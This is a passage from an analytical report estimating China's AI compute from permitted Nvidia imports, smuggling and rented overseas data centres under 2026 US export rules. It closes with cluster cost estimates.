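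Displacement is more plausible over several years, because demand affects what companies decide to build. If Chinese firms could buy all the H200s they wanted, CXMT would have less reason to switch from profitable ordinary memory to HBM in 2027 and 2028, and China could make fewer AI chips in 2029 and 2030. Software for domestic chips might also improve more slowly, because there would be fewer projects like Meituan's LongCat-2.0, which help to find and fix the faults that make those chips hard to use.

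Beijing seems to take this possibility seriously. It has let in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and told firms to use domestic chips for running models. If it keeps rationing imports this way, the imported chips will mostly be ones that Huawei could not have replaced, so they will add almost their full computing power to the national total.

Frequent changes in US policy weaken the argument about leverage. Within eight months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, refused the B30A and approved the H200. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University, told Kok and colleagues that China had learned not to depend on the goodwill of individual American business leaders. Because Washington might cut off supply at any time, Chinese firms have a reason to pay for alternatives even while they keep buying American chips.

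No one has directly measured how much unrestricted imports would reduce Chinese chip output, but a reasonable allowance is up to a quarter of an H100e by 2030 for each H100e bought from Nvidia. Beijing could cancel out this effect by ordering state firms to buy Ascends and subsidizing CXMT's HBM lines whether or not they make a profit.

### Signs of tightening in November 2026

Several events in late 2026 make large sales less likely in the near term. The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on 16 November, and Nvidia disclosed the next day that it had stopped H200 shipments. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, but George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects the company to "double down on compliance" so that nobody can accuse it again of being too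 close to China. In Congress, supporters of the AI Overwatch Act have been trying since at least January to restore legislators' oversight of such exports, according to Introl.

None of this repealed the January rule, and Nvidia could resume shipments under existing licenses. The administration has changed its policy on chip sales to China often enough that another reversal before 2030 would not be surprising. Nvidia is not counting on one and has left Chinese data center sales out of its revenue forecasts since at least August.

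### Annual imports in each scenario

In the tightened scenario, permitted imports are zero. Beijing could respond by letting in the H200s already in Hong Kong, which would provide a one-time addition of up to 0.6 million H100e.

The unchanged scenario assumes that Washington keeps the January rule and Beijing keeps rationing. China would import no H200s if Nvidia never resumed shipments and the chips in Hong Kong stayed there. Releasing that stockpile over three years would bring in 0.2 million a year. A central estimate of 0.1 million seems fair because Beijing reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Graphics cards could add more. Delivering the current order over two years would supply at most 0.45 million H100e a year, and the central estimate of 0.2 million allows for lower performance and possible Chinese restrictions.

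The loosened scenario has a much wider range. At the low end, Beijing lets firms buy about as many H200s each year as the present cap allows in total, by Introl's reading. The central estimate assumes that Chinese firms can buy current chips and spend the $50 billion a year that Huang described. Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026 will be around $380 billion, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce 23 million H100e, so the average price is about $16,500 per H100e. At that price, $50 billion buys 3 million H100e. At the high end, the price halves by the late 2020s and the same money buys 6 million H100e. If Washington allowed only H200s, $50 billion would buy about 1.7 million of them at $30,000 each.

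| Scenario | H200-class or better (million H100e a year) | Graphics cards (million H100e a year) | Central total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 0–0.2 | 0–0.45 | 0.3 |
| Loosened | 1–6 | Not counted separately | 3 |

At the central rates, imports from mid-2027 to mid-2030 would total 0.9 million H100e in the unchanged scenario and 9 million in the loosened one. The loosened total equals three-quarters of the 12 million Chinese-made H100e in the middle path, or a slightly larger share if imports reduce domestic production. The imported chips could contribute more to training than all the domestic ones, because 9 million H100e from Nvidia would do 1.5 times as much useful work as 12 million Chinese-made H100e if Nvidia clusters still achieved 40% utilization and Ascend clusters 20%.

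## How many restricted chips reach China by smuggling?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, nearly five times the number of H200s that Nvidia appears to have sold to China under license in the six months to October 2026. The estimate covers only finished chips and servers that physically entered China. Ascend chips that contain smuggled HBM count as Chinese production.

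### Two ways to estimate hidden sales

Smuggled chips leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach users in China, usually through dealers. Epoch AI calls these steps diversion and resale. It estimated the number of chips at each step separately, since the two totals should be roughly equal.

Epoch AI built a database of alleged chip smuggling from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. The larger involves about 141,000 H100e. In that case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a firm in Southeast Asia that passed servers on to China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that prosecutors give a figure of only $510 million for the servers that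 reached China. But the indictment also alleges that most of the firm's servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that the servers that reached China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from none to all of the roughly 50,000 missing chips (about 111,000 H100e) went to China.

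The simulation then corrects for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody has reported. Its median assumptions are that 80% of the reported volume is real and that reports cover 25% of all smuggling. With those two values, and midpoints for Supermicro and Megaspeed, a rough version of the calculation is

192,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's full simulation of diversion has a median of 530,000.

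The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for higher sales from April to July 2025, when the US had banned the H20 and one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the total. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

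### Why the range is so wide

Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. The rough calculation gives 190,000 H100e if that share is 80% and 1.5 million if it is 10%. These two results span almost all of Epoch AI's range for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

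The estimate also depends heavily on how many of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The same calculation gives about 440,000 H100e if none did and 790,000 if all did. The US government added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in November 2026, but this does little to settle the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule cites a risk of diversion without stating that any occurred.

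Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the two estimates err independently. But they partly rely on the same cases, and dealers may have sold some of the servers in the Supermicro indictment. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

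### Earlier estimates

Smuggling has grown much faster than early forecasts suggested. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) expected only hundreds of controlled chips to reach China in 2023. It estimated that smugglers could move 5,500 in 2025, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000, if they aimed for large quantities and governments took no new countermeasures. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about 50 times as many and above the top of the range.

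Grunewald and Aird anticipated how the trade would grow. They thought shell companies placing small orders might smuggle 1,500 chips in 2025, while real cloud companies acting as fronts and buying in bulk might smuggle 14,000. Megaspeed's alleged conduct resembles the cloud-company method.

Grunewald and Fist later estimated for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The three estimates broadly agree, which is not very surprising because ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure as its starting point for 2025 and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. Epoch AI's total in H100e is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

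### The gap in Malaysia's trade data

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling could produce such a gap if exporters mislabel restricted chips and Chinese importers declare them truthfully. The importers have no reason to lie, because China does not ban buying the chips. Exporters in Malaysia do, because they have needed a permit to ship American AI chips since July 2025. In June 2026, Malaysian officials seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*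 (2026) reports that officials intercepted another shipment of mislabeled servers that October.

But the two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. Customs agencies often record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a firm sends a Malaysian-made server to China through Singapore or Hong Kong, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to somewhere else. The two countries may also classify the same goods differently.

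Malaysia makes enough ordinary servers for this to matter. Supermicro's plant in Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). If an ordinary rack costs $100,000, the $3.2 billion gap equals 32,000 racks, or a little over six months of that plant's maximum output. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

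Even if the entire $3.2 billion trade gap is smuggling, it would account for only part of Epoch AI's total. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $17,700 per H100e at the manufacturer's price, and smuggled chips have typically resold for 1.5 to 2 times that price. At $17,700 to $35,400 per H100e, $3.2 billion would buy 90,000 to 180,000 H100e. Some of these could be the same chips as in the diversion cases, so adding the trade gap to Epoch AI's estimate could count them twice.

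### Could smuggled chips support a large training run?

Many smuggled chips arrive in batches far too small for a large training run. One dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 worth $13.4 million in total, or about the price of one eight-chip server per shipment. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, in purchases hidden inside much larger contracts.

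A developer who collected many such lots could end up with a mix of A100s, H100s, H200s and B200s. In most large runs the chips must exchange results at every step, so the fastest chips would spend much of their time waiting for the slowest.

Data center companies can solve part of this problem by buying chips from several dealers and renting them out together. In May 2025 dealers began selling B200s to suppliers of data centers that serve Chinese AI groups, according to the Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) describes Chinese loan records listing up to $270 million of AI equipment that companies linked to Megaspeed's former controller had used to secure financing. Much of this equipment was registered at a single Shanghai data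 center.

If all of that equipment were smuggled Nvidia hardware, it would come to roughly 8,000 to 15,000 H100e at the prices above. A 100-day training run on those chips at 30% utilization would use 4 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, about two to three times the estimate for Kimi K3. That is a useful amount of compute today, but small by 2030 standards.

The same site shows that smugglers can move very large machines. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that the site's equipment included a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had claimed that such systems were too big to smuggle. The server maker Gigabyte matched the serial numbers to its sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, and says it does not know how the hardware reached China.

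At about 2.5 H100e per chip, a frontier cluster of 100,000 H100e would take around 560 racks, weighing more than 800 tonnes in total. Eight-chip servers are easier to smuggle, and developers trained many earlier models on servers of that size. A training run without full racks would be less efficient but still possible.

The high price is a bigger obstacle. AsiaOne reported an October 2026 asking price for H200 servers that works out to about $109,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion buys about 9,000 H200s, compared with 33,000 at $30,000 each. Owners of smuggled servers would also struggle to get repairs from the manufacturer, because the serial number could expose the smuggler. Parts fail frequently in a large cluster, so owners would need a stock of expensive spares.

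Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Chinese firms have also rented Blackwells abroad, so this doesn't show that the models were trained on smuggled chips. Smuggled chips can help a large run indirectly if the developer uses them for experiments or to serve users while its best cluster trains the model. For a training run on smuggled chips, 30% utilization seems a fair assumption, compared with 40% for a well-supported Nvidia cluster and 20% for Ascends.

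### Will enforcement reduce the flow?

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed licenses to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely transit points. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for this choice. A week later, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

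Licenses should work best against companies that buy openly in bulk and divert the chips later, because officials can examine the buyer before anything ships. Megaspeed and the Supermicro customer allegedly did this, and together they account for most of the computing power in Epoch AI's database. Licenses do less to stop smugglers who already lie about what they are shipping. Prosecutors say Hao Global, a Texas company, labeled Nvidia chips as "adapter modules" in a scheme worth $160 million. Smugglers can also change routes, and C4ADS traced shipments through Vietnam and India, which are not on the new list.

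US cooperation with the transit countries is uneven. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other firms. Malaysia requires no license to import AI chips, and its data centers do not have to disclose who uses them.

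Location checks could reveal a diversion much sooner than an investigation of serial numbers. A chip would reply to a signal from a trusted server, and the delay would show the maximum distance between them. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai, some 3,700 km away, would take at least about 37 milliseconds. Software on the chip could lengthen this delay but not shorten it. An owner could still disconnect the chip, so officials would have to investigate chips that stopped replying, and many older chips might never get the feature. Grunewald and Aird proposed a simpler measure in 2023, a register of who owns each controlled chip abroad, backed by random inspections.

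The incentives to smuggle are also likely to grow. If the January 2026 license rule stays as it is, the best legal chip will fall further behind each year. If the US restricts the rental of computing power abroad, some of the firms that lose access may turn to smugglers. Each smuggled chip will also be more powerful. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply an average of 1.7 H100e per smuggled chip, and that average could rise to 3 or more if most of the chips are Blackwells and their successors.

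### Annual smuggling in each scenario

In the unchanged scenario, the new licenses and recent prosecutions cut the number of smuggled chips to 140,000 a year, half the 2025 level. At 3 H100e each, that comes to about 0.4 million H100e a year. At the high end, smugglers find new routes, the number stays at 280,000 and the average chip equals 5 H100e, for a total of 1.4 million H100e a year. That would be less than 2% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

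In the tightened scenario, location checks and closer cooperation with transit countries cut the number of smuggled chips to about a tenth of the 2025 level. In the loosened scenario, Chinese firms have less need for smugglers because they can buy or rent good chips legally. Epoch AI notes that black-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the H20 ban in 2025. Some smuggling would probably continue if the US allowed only H200s, since buyers would still want newer chips.

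| Scenario | Central number of chips a year | Central estimate (million H100e a year) | Range (million H100e a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.02–0.3 |
| Unchanged | 140,000 | 0.4 | 0.1–1.4 |
| Loosened | 70,000 | 0.2 | 0–0.7 |

These are judgments based on the 2025 estimate, and the ranges do not include that estimate's full uncertainty. At the central rate in the unchanged scenario, smugglers would bring in 1.2 million H100e between mid-2027 and mid-2030, compared with 0.9 million from permitted imports and about 10 million from Chinese chipmakers on the middle path.

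## How much training can Chinese firms do in data centers abroad?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally train a model on Nvidia's best chips if another company owned the chips and they stayed outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover selling computing capacity through the cloud. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese firms were using about 1.03 million H100e this way at the start of 2026, more than they had obtained from legal imports and smuggling combined.

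### Renting chips and leasing sites

The simplest method is to rent chips from a foreign cloud company. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, equal to about 37,500 H100e. If the provider put them all in one well-connected cluster, Tencent could do a run of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization, almost twice what Huawei's whole Horinger site could have done in August. ByteDance has a smaller arrangement in Norway. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rents from the British company Nscale and provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

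A firm that wants much more can lease whole sites. A developer signs a long lease with one large tenant, borrows against the expected rent and builds the data center to the tenant's requirements. DayOne, a Singapore company with a large campus in Johor, Malaysia, works largely this way. One customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance, supplied 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. The two largest customers together supplied 84%. In October DayOne secured another $3.67 billion to expand in Johor. These figures don't show how many chips ByteDance uses there.

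A third company often owns the chips in a leased building. A Chinese-headquartered firm needs an American license to buy them anywhere in the world, as the Bureau confirmed in June 2026 guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A "neocloud", a company that specializes in renting out AI chips, can buy them instead. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Washington blacklisted Speedmatrix in November, along with other companies linked to Megaspeed.

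The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new data center capacity for five to seven years. A contract that began in 2026 would last until at least 2031, if the operator could still honor it.

### Estimates of offshore capacity

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Excluding what American AI developers use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners reduces that to about 9 million available to rent. This is a ceiling, because Chinese firms could reach it only by renting every available chip in the world. The lower figure is the total of the deals that journalists have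 reported. King thinks the true amount is probably close to this total, if the reports are accurate.

Press reports surely miss some deals, and ChinaTalk allows for this in its estimate of 1.03 million H100e abroad. With about 2 million H100e inside China, offshore chips would make up 25% of the total available to Chinese firms using King's lower figure. The share is more than a third using ChinaTalk's totals, so about 30% is a fair middle figure.

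Bank lending offers a rough check. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) puts the recent boom in lending to Southeast Asian data centers at $48 billion, and Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) links 32% to 63% of the region's capacity to China. If the same share of the loans went to China-linked projects and was spent entirely on chips at $16,500 per H100e, it would pay for 0.9 to 1.8 million H100e. Some of the money pays for buildings and power equipment, but owners also invest their own funds. The result at least has the right order of magnitude.

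Chinese firms' computing capacity abroad was growing rapidly before the new rule. A projection attributed to the Institute for Progress put it at 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million at the end of 2027. The 2026 figure looks low, since ChinaTalk had already counted that much by the end of 2025. If offshore capacity grew 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold in 2026, like the rest of the Chinese stock, it is now 1.5 to 2.6 million H100e. The lower end seems more likely, because King and the Institute for Progress both give smaller figures than ChinaTalk.

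### Earlier attempts to limit access

The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips in each country instead of regulating who used them. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries' imports through 2027 at a total processing performance of 790 million each, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could have doubled its cap by adopting controls like those of the United States. Even at the doubled cap, Chinese firms would have needed the full allowance of ten countries to reach the capacity ChinaTalk counted. Approved American cloud companies, however, could have built beyond the caps. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

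A more direct bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access itself, and the House has passed it, according to Tang (2026), *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. The Senate has not, though several senators have proposed their own chip controls.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the chips rather than the cloud service. Anyone who wants to export advanced chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to firms headquartered in China, or to customers from Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data center is, and whether the customer gets access directly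 or through an intermediary.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s (about three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway have more than six times that performance. The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting chips among buildings that are networked to work as one. In 100 days at 40% utilization, a developer with 760 H100s could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate for Kimi K3. Garcia Herrero concludes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the limit covers almost any AI data center.

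The same rule introduced the anti-smuggling licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licenses if the exporter files reports. 황 writes that The Information had reported a draft that also listed Norway and South Africa. Norway's omission does not allow Nscale to keep supplying ByteDance, because the limit on significant computing power applies everywhere.

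The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. Data centers that were already supplying Chinese firms when it took effect have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a license to continue. This grace period seems to help only operators already providing service. Chinese cloud companies and AI developers rushed to reserve capacity abroad in the week before the rule, according to 황, but a site that had not yet installed its chips would need a license to receive them.

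The Bureau exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, and promises to review other applications case by case. Its policy on ownership is stricter. The January H200 rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers outside China (Federal Register, 2026). If the Bureau applies both policies as written, a Chinese firm is more likely to get approval to rent a cluster in Johor than to buy one.

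### The first three weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and said the company's next model would now take longer to train (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Lau's statement is the better evidence that leading Chinese developers depend on offshore chips for training and not just for serving foreign users.

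Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Huawei is already sold out, so the extra money will mostly raise prices or change who gets the chips in 2027.

Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four loans worth a total of $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders by late November, though nobody had reported a cancellation. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, a former supplier of Megaspeed. Some lenders now want to see an American license before they release money for chips. Their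 caution could make the rule more effective than government inspections would, because neoclouds need loans to buy the chips.

Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, which also makes it harder to open new sites there. Neoclouds with existing sites in the region are trying to sell American buyers the capacity meant for Chinese firms, according to the head of Liquid Compute, a startup that tracks rental prices (quoted in Stan 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*). The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. That is still 58% higher than a year earlier, so owners should find new customers fairly easily. Once American firms have signed long contracts for those chips, Chinese firms could not quickly regain access to them even if Washington repealed the rule.

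A smuggled B300 server costs up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen. If it holds the usual eight chips, that is up to $425,000 per chip, enough to rent a B300 abroad around the clock for more than six years at the November price. Chinese firms therefore have a strong financial reason to look for ways around the rule.

It is uncertain how much of the planned capacity will be lost. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said operators reserve electricity long before they have customers, to lock in the price. Some of the lost capacity might therefore never have held any chips.

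### How the rule could fail

Chinese firms could fill foreign data centers with Chinese chips. Alibaba has its own AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, and plans to build data centers both in China and abroad. But each Ascend or Zhenwu chip installed abroad is one fewer in China, so this would move computing power without adding any. Having TSMC make new chips for a friendly designer in Singapore would add some. The rule accounts for this by leaving chip designers in the countries that now need licenses with fewer ways to show a foundry that their products are not restricted AI chips.

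Changing the customer's ownership looks more promising. The rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. ByteDance's Spring is clearly covered, but a developer that genuinely moved its headquarters to Singapore, or a joint venture under a non-Chinese parent, might not be. Data centers have to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership or control, and the rule also covers supplying computing power "for" a Chinese firm through a middleman. A small company could perhaps hide behind such a structure, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would attract attention from the seller, the bank and the electricity supplier, and few buyers of that size could plausibly be anyone but one of the largest Chinese firms.

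The exemption for recommender systems is a bigger weakness. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommenders, and the Nvidia chips that run them can also train language models. A data center operator would have to monitor its tenant's work to know which the chips were doing, and neither company has much reason to want that. Even a firm that used the exemption honestly could move its recommender abroad and free its chips in China for other work.

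Chinese firms may also be able to rent chips inside the United States. The license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so if an American cloud company buys chips and runs them in Texas, renting them to a Chinese customer still appears to be legal. According to the Wiley Rein alert, the rule narrows the Bureau's old position on cloud services without overturning it. Lawler's bill would address remote access more directly. For now, the main protection is that American cloud companies have other customers for their chips and would face an outcry in Congress if they rented a frontier-scale cluster to ByteDance.

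The enforcement terms for existing sites are also weak. An operator that keeps serving Chinese customers after February without a license will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it wants and would be content to collect rent until the contract ends. Morrison Foerster adds that the Bureau's claims about the legal status of past deployments are contestable, so some operators may fight in court instead of applying for a license.

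The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must also enforce a rule it did not write. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." But Washington can pressure host governments. The rule threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia told its data centers to comply within two days of the announcement, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

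Generous licensing could undo the rule most quickly, because Chinese firms wouldn't need to evade it. Case-by-case review lets the administration approve a great deal or almost nothing without changing the rule. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. Licenses for offshore data centers would be an easy concession in trade talks.

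### Would a developer put its largest run abroad?

Distance need not make offshore chips unsuitable for large training runs, because the constant traffic between chips can all stay inside one building in Johor. The developer in Beijing only has to send the data and collect the model. At four bytes per token, the 35 trillion tokens used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0 would take up 140 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 31 hours. ChinaTalk argued that delays over long distances probably do make offshore chips unsuitable for such runs, but a reader objected in its comments that the greater obstacle is Chinese law on sending user data abroad.

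Data rules probably affect only part of training. Pre-training relies heavily on public text and code, much of which a developer could collect outside China. Conversations with Chinese users are more valuable in the later stages of training, which a firm could run in China. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, so the rules have not been prohibitive so far.

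Power is not an obvious obstacle either. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 MW, an average of 200 MW each, though this includes ordinary data centers and capacity that operators may never use. If each H100e needs about 1 kW, including cooling, a 200 MW site could hold 200,000 H100e, enough for a run of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is ten times the Horinger example.

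The risk of losing access is harder to manage. Washington could refuse to renew a license or put the operator on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. The developer would not lose the model, since training software regularly saves its progress. A saved copy of a model the size of LongCat-2.0 might take up 20 to 30 terabytes, which the same connection could send to China in under seven hours. But the developer would need another cluster of similar size to continue training. If that cluster used Ascends, engineers would first have to adapt the software, and utilization would then be about half as high. A cautious firm might prefer to rent several medium-sized sites abroad for experiments and shorter runs, and keep its best chips at home for the longest run.

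### Offshore capacity in each scenario

The estimates below are for the stock of offshore chips that Chinese firms could use in mid-2030, starting from 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2026.

In the tightened scenario, the US closes the recommender exemption, denies nearly all licenses and persuades host countries to check who uses the chips. The remaining capacity is mostly below the threshold. Supplying 100,000 H100e would take more than 130 separate sites of 760 H100s each, and no developer could combine them into one large run.

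The unchanged scenario assumes that Chinese firms keep about half of their current capacity through existing contracts, licenses and evasion, and add 0.25 million H100e a year from 2027, so losses and gains roughly cancel out. At the low end, most operators switch to American customers by the February deadline and the Bureau grants few licenses. At the high end, the Bureau approves most license applications and capacity grows 30% a year.

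In the loosened scenario, the US government lets Chinese firms rent freely again. Growth of 50% a year would bring the stock to about 6 million H100e. Growth might be only 20% if banks and operators remained wary of another policy reversal. Doubling every year would be slower than the projection attributed to the Institute for Progress, but sustaining it until 2030 would still be remarkable.

| Scenario | Central estimate, mid-2030 (million H100e) | Range (million H100e) |
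|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 0.1 | 0–0.5 |
| Unchanged | 1.5 | 0.3–4 |
| Loosened | 6 | 3–17 |

The offshore figures for the loosened scenario cannot simply be added to its 9 million H100e of permitted imports, because firms would rent and buy chips from the same budgets. There is little such overlap in the unchanged scenario, where 1.5 million offshore H100e at 40% utilization would do as much training as 3 million Chinese-made H100e at 20%. Those 3 million would be a quarter of what Chinese chipmakers produce by mid-2030 on the middle path.

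## Can Chinese firms pay for a frontier-scale cluster?

Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in operation, holds about 1.1 million H100e and cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A Chinese company using Chinese chips would have to pay much more for the same computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's Horinger site at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e, or about $79,000 each. At that price, a million H100e would cost $79 billion. ByteDance might be able to pay that over a year or two. Tencent and Alibaba would need longer, and no Chinese start-up could afford anything close to that.

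### What a million H100e costs

The Horinger figure is an estimate based on power capacity, not an observed Chinese price. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies a flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment to every data center, whatever chips it uses. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. The estimate for Colossus 2 is lower, at $32,000 per H100e, because it needs 0.85 kW per H100e, while Horinger needs 2.1 kW. The same method puts the building due to open at Horinger in early 2028, which will probably hold Ascend 950DTs, at $5.1 billion for 37,000 H100e, or $138,000 each.

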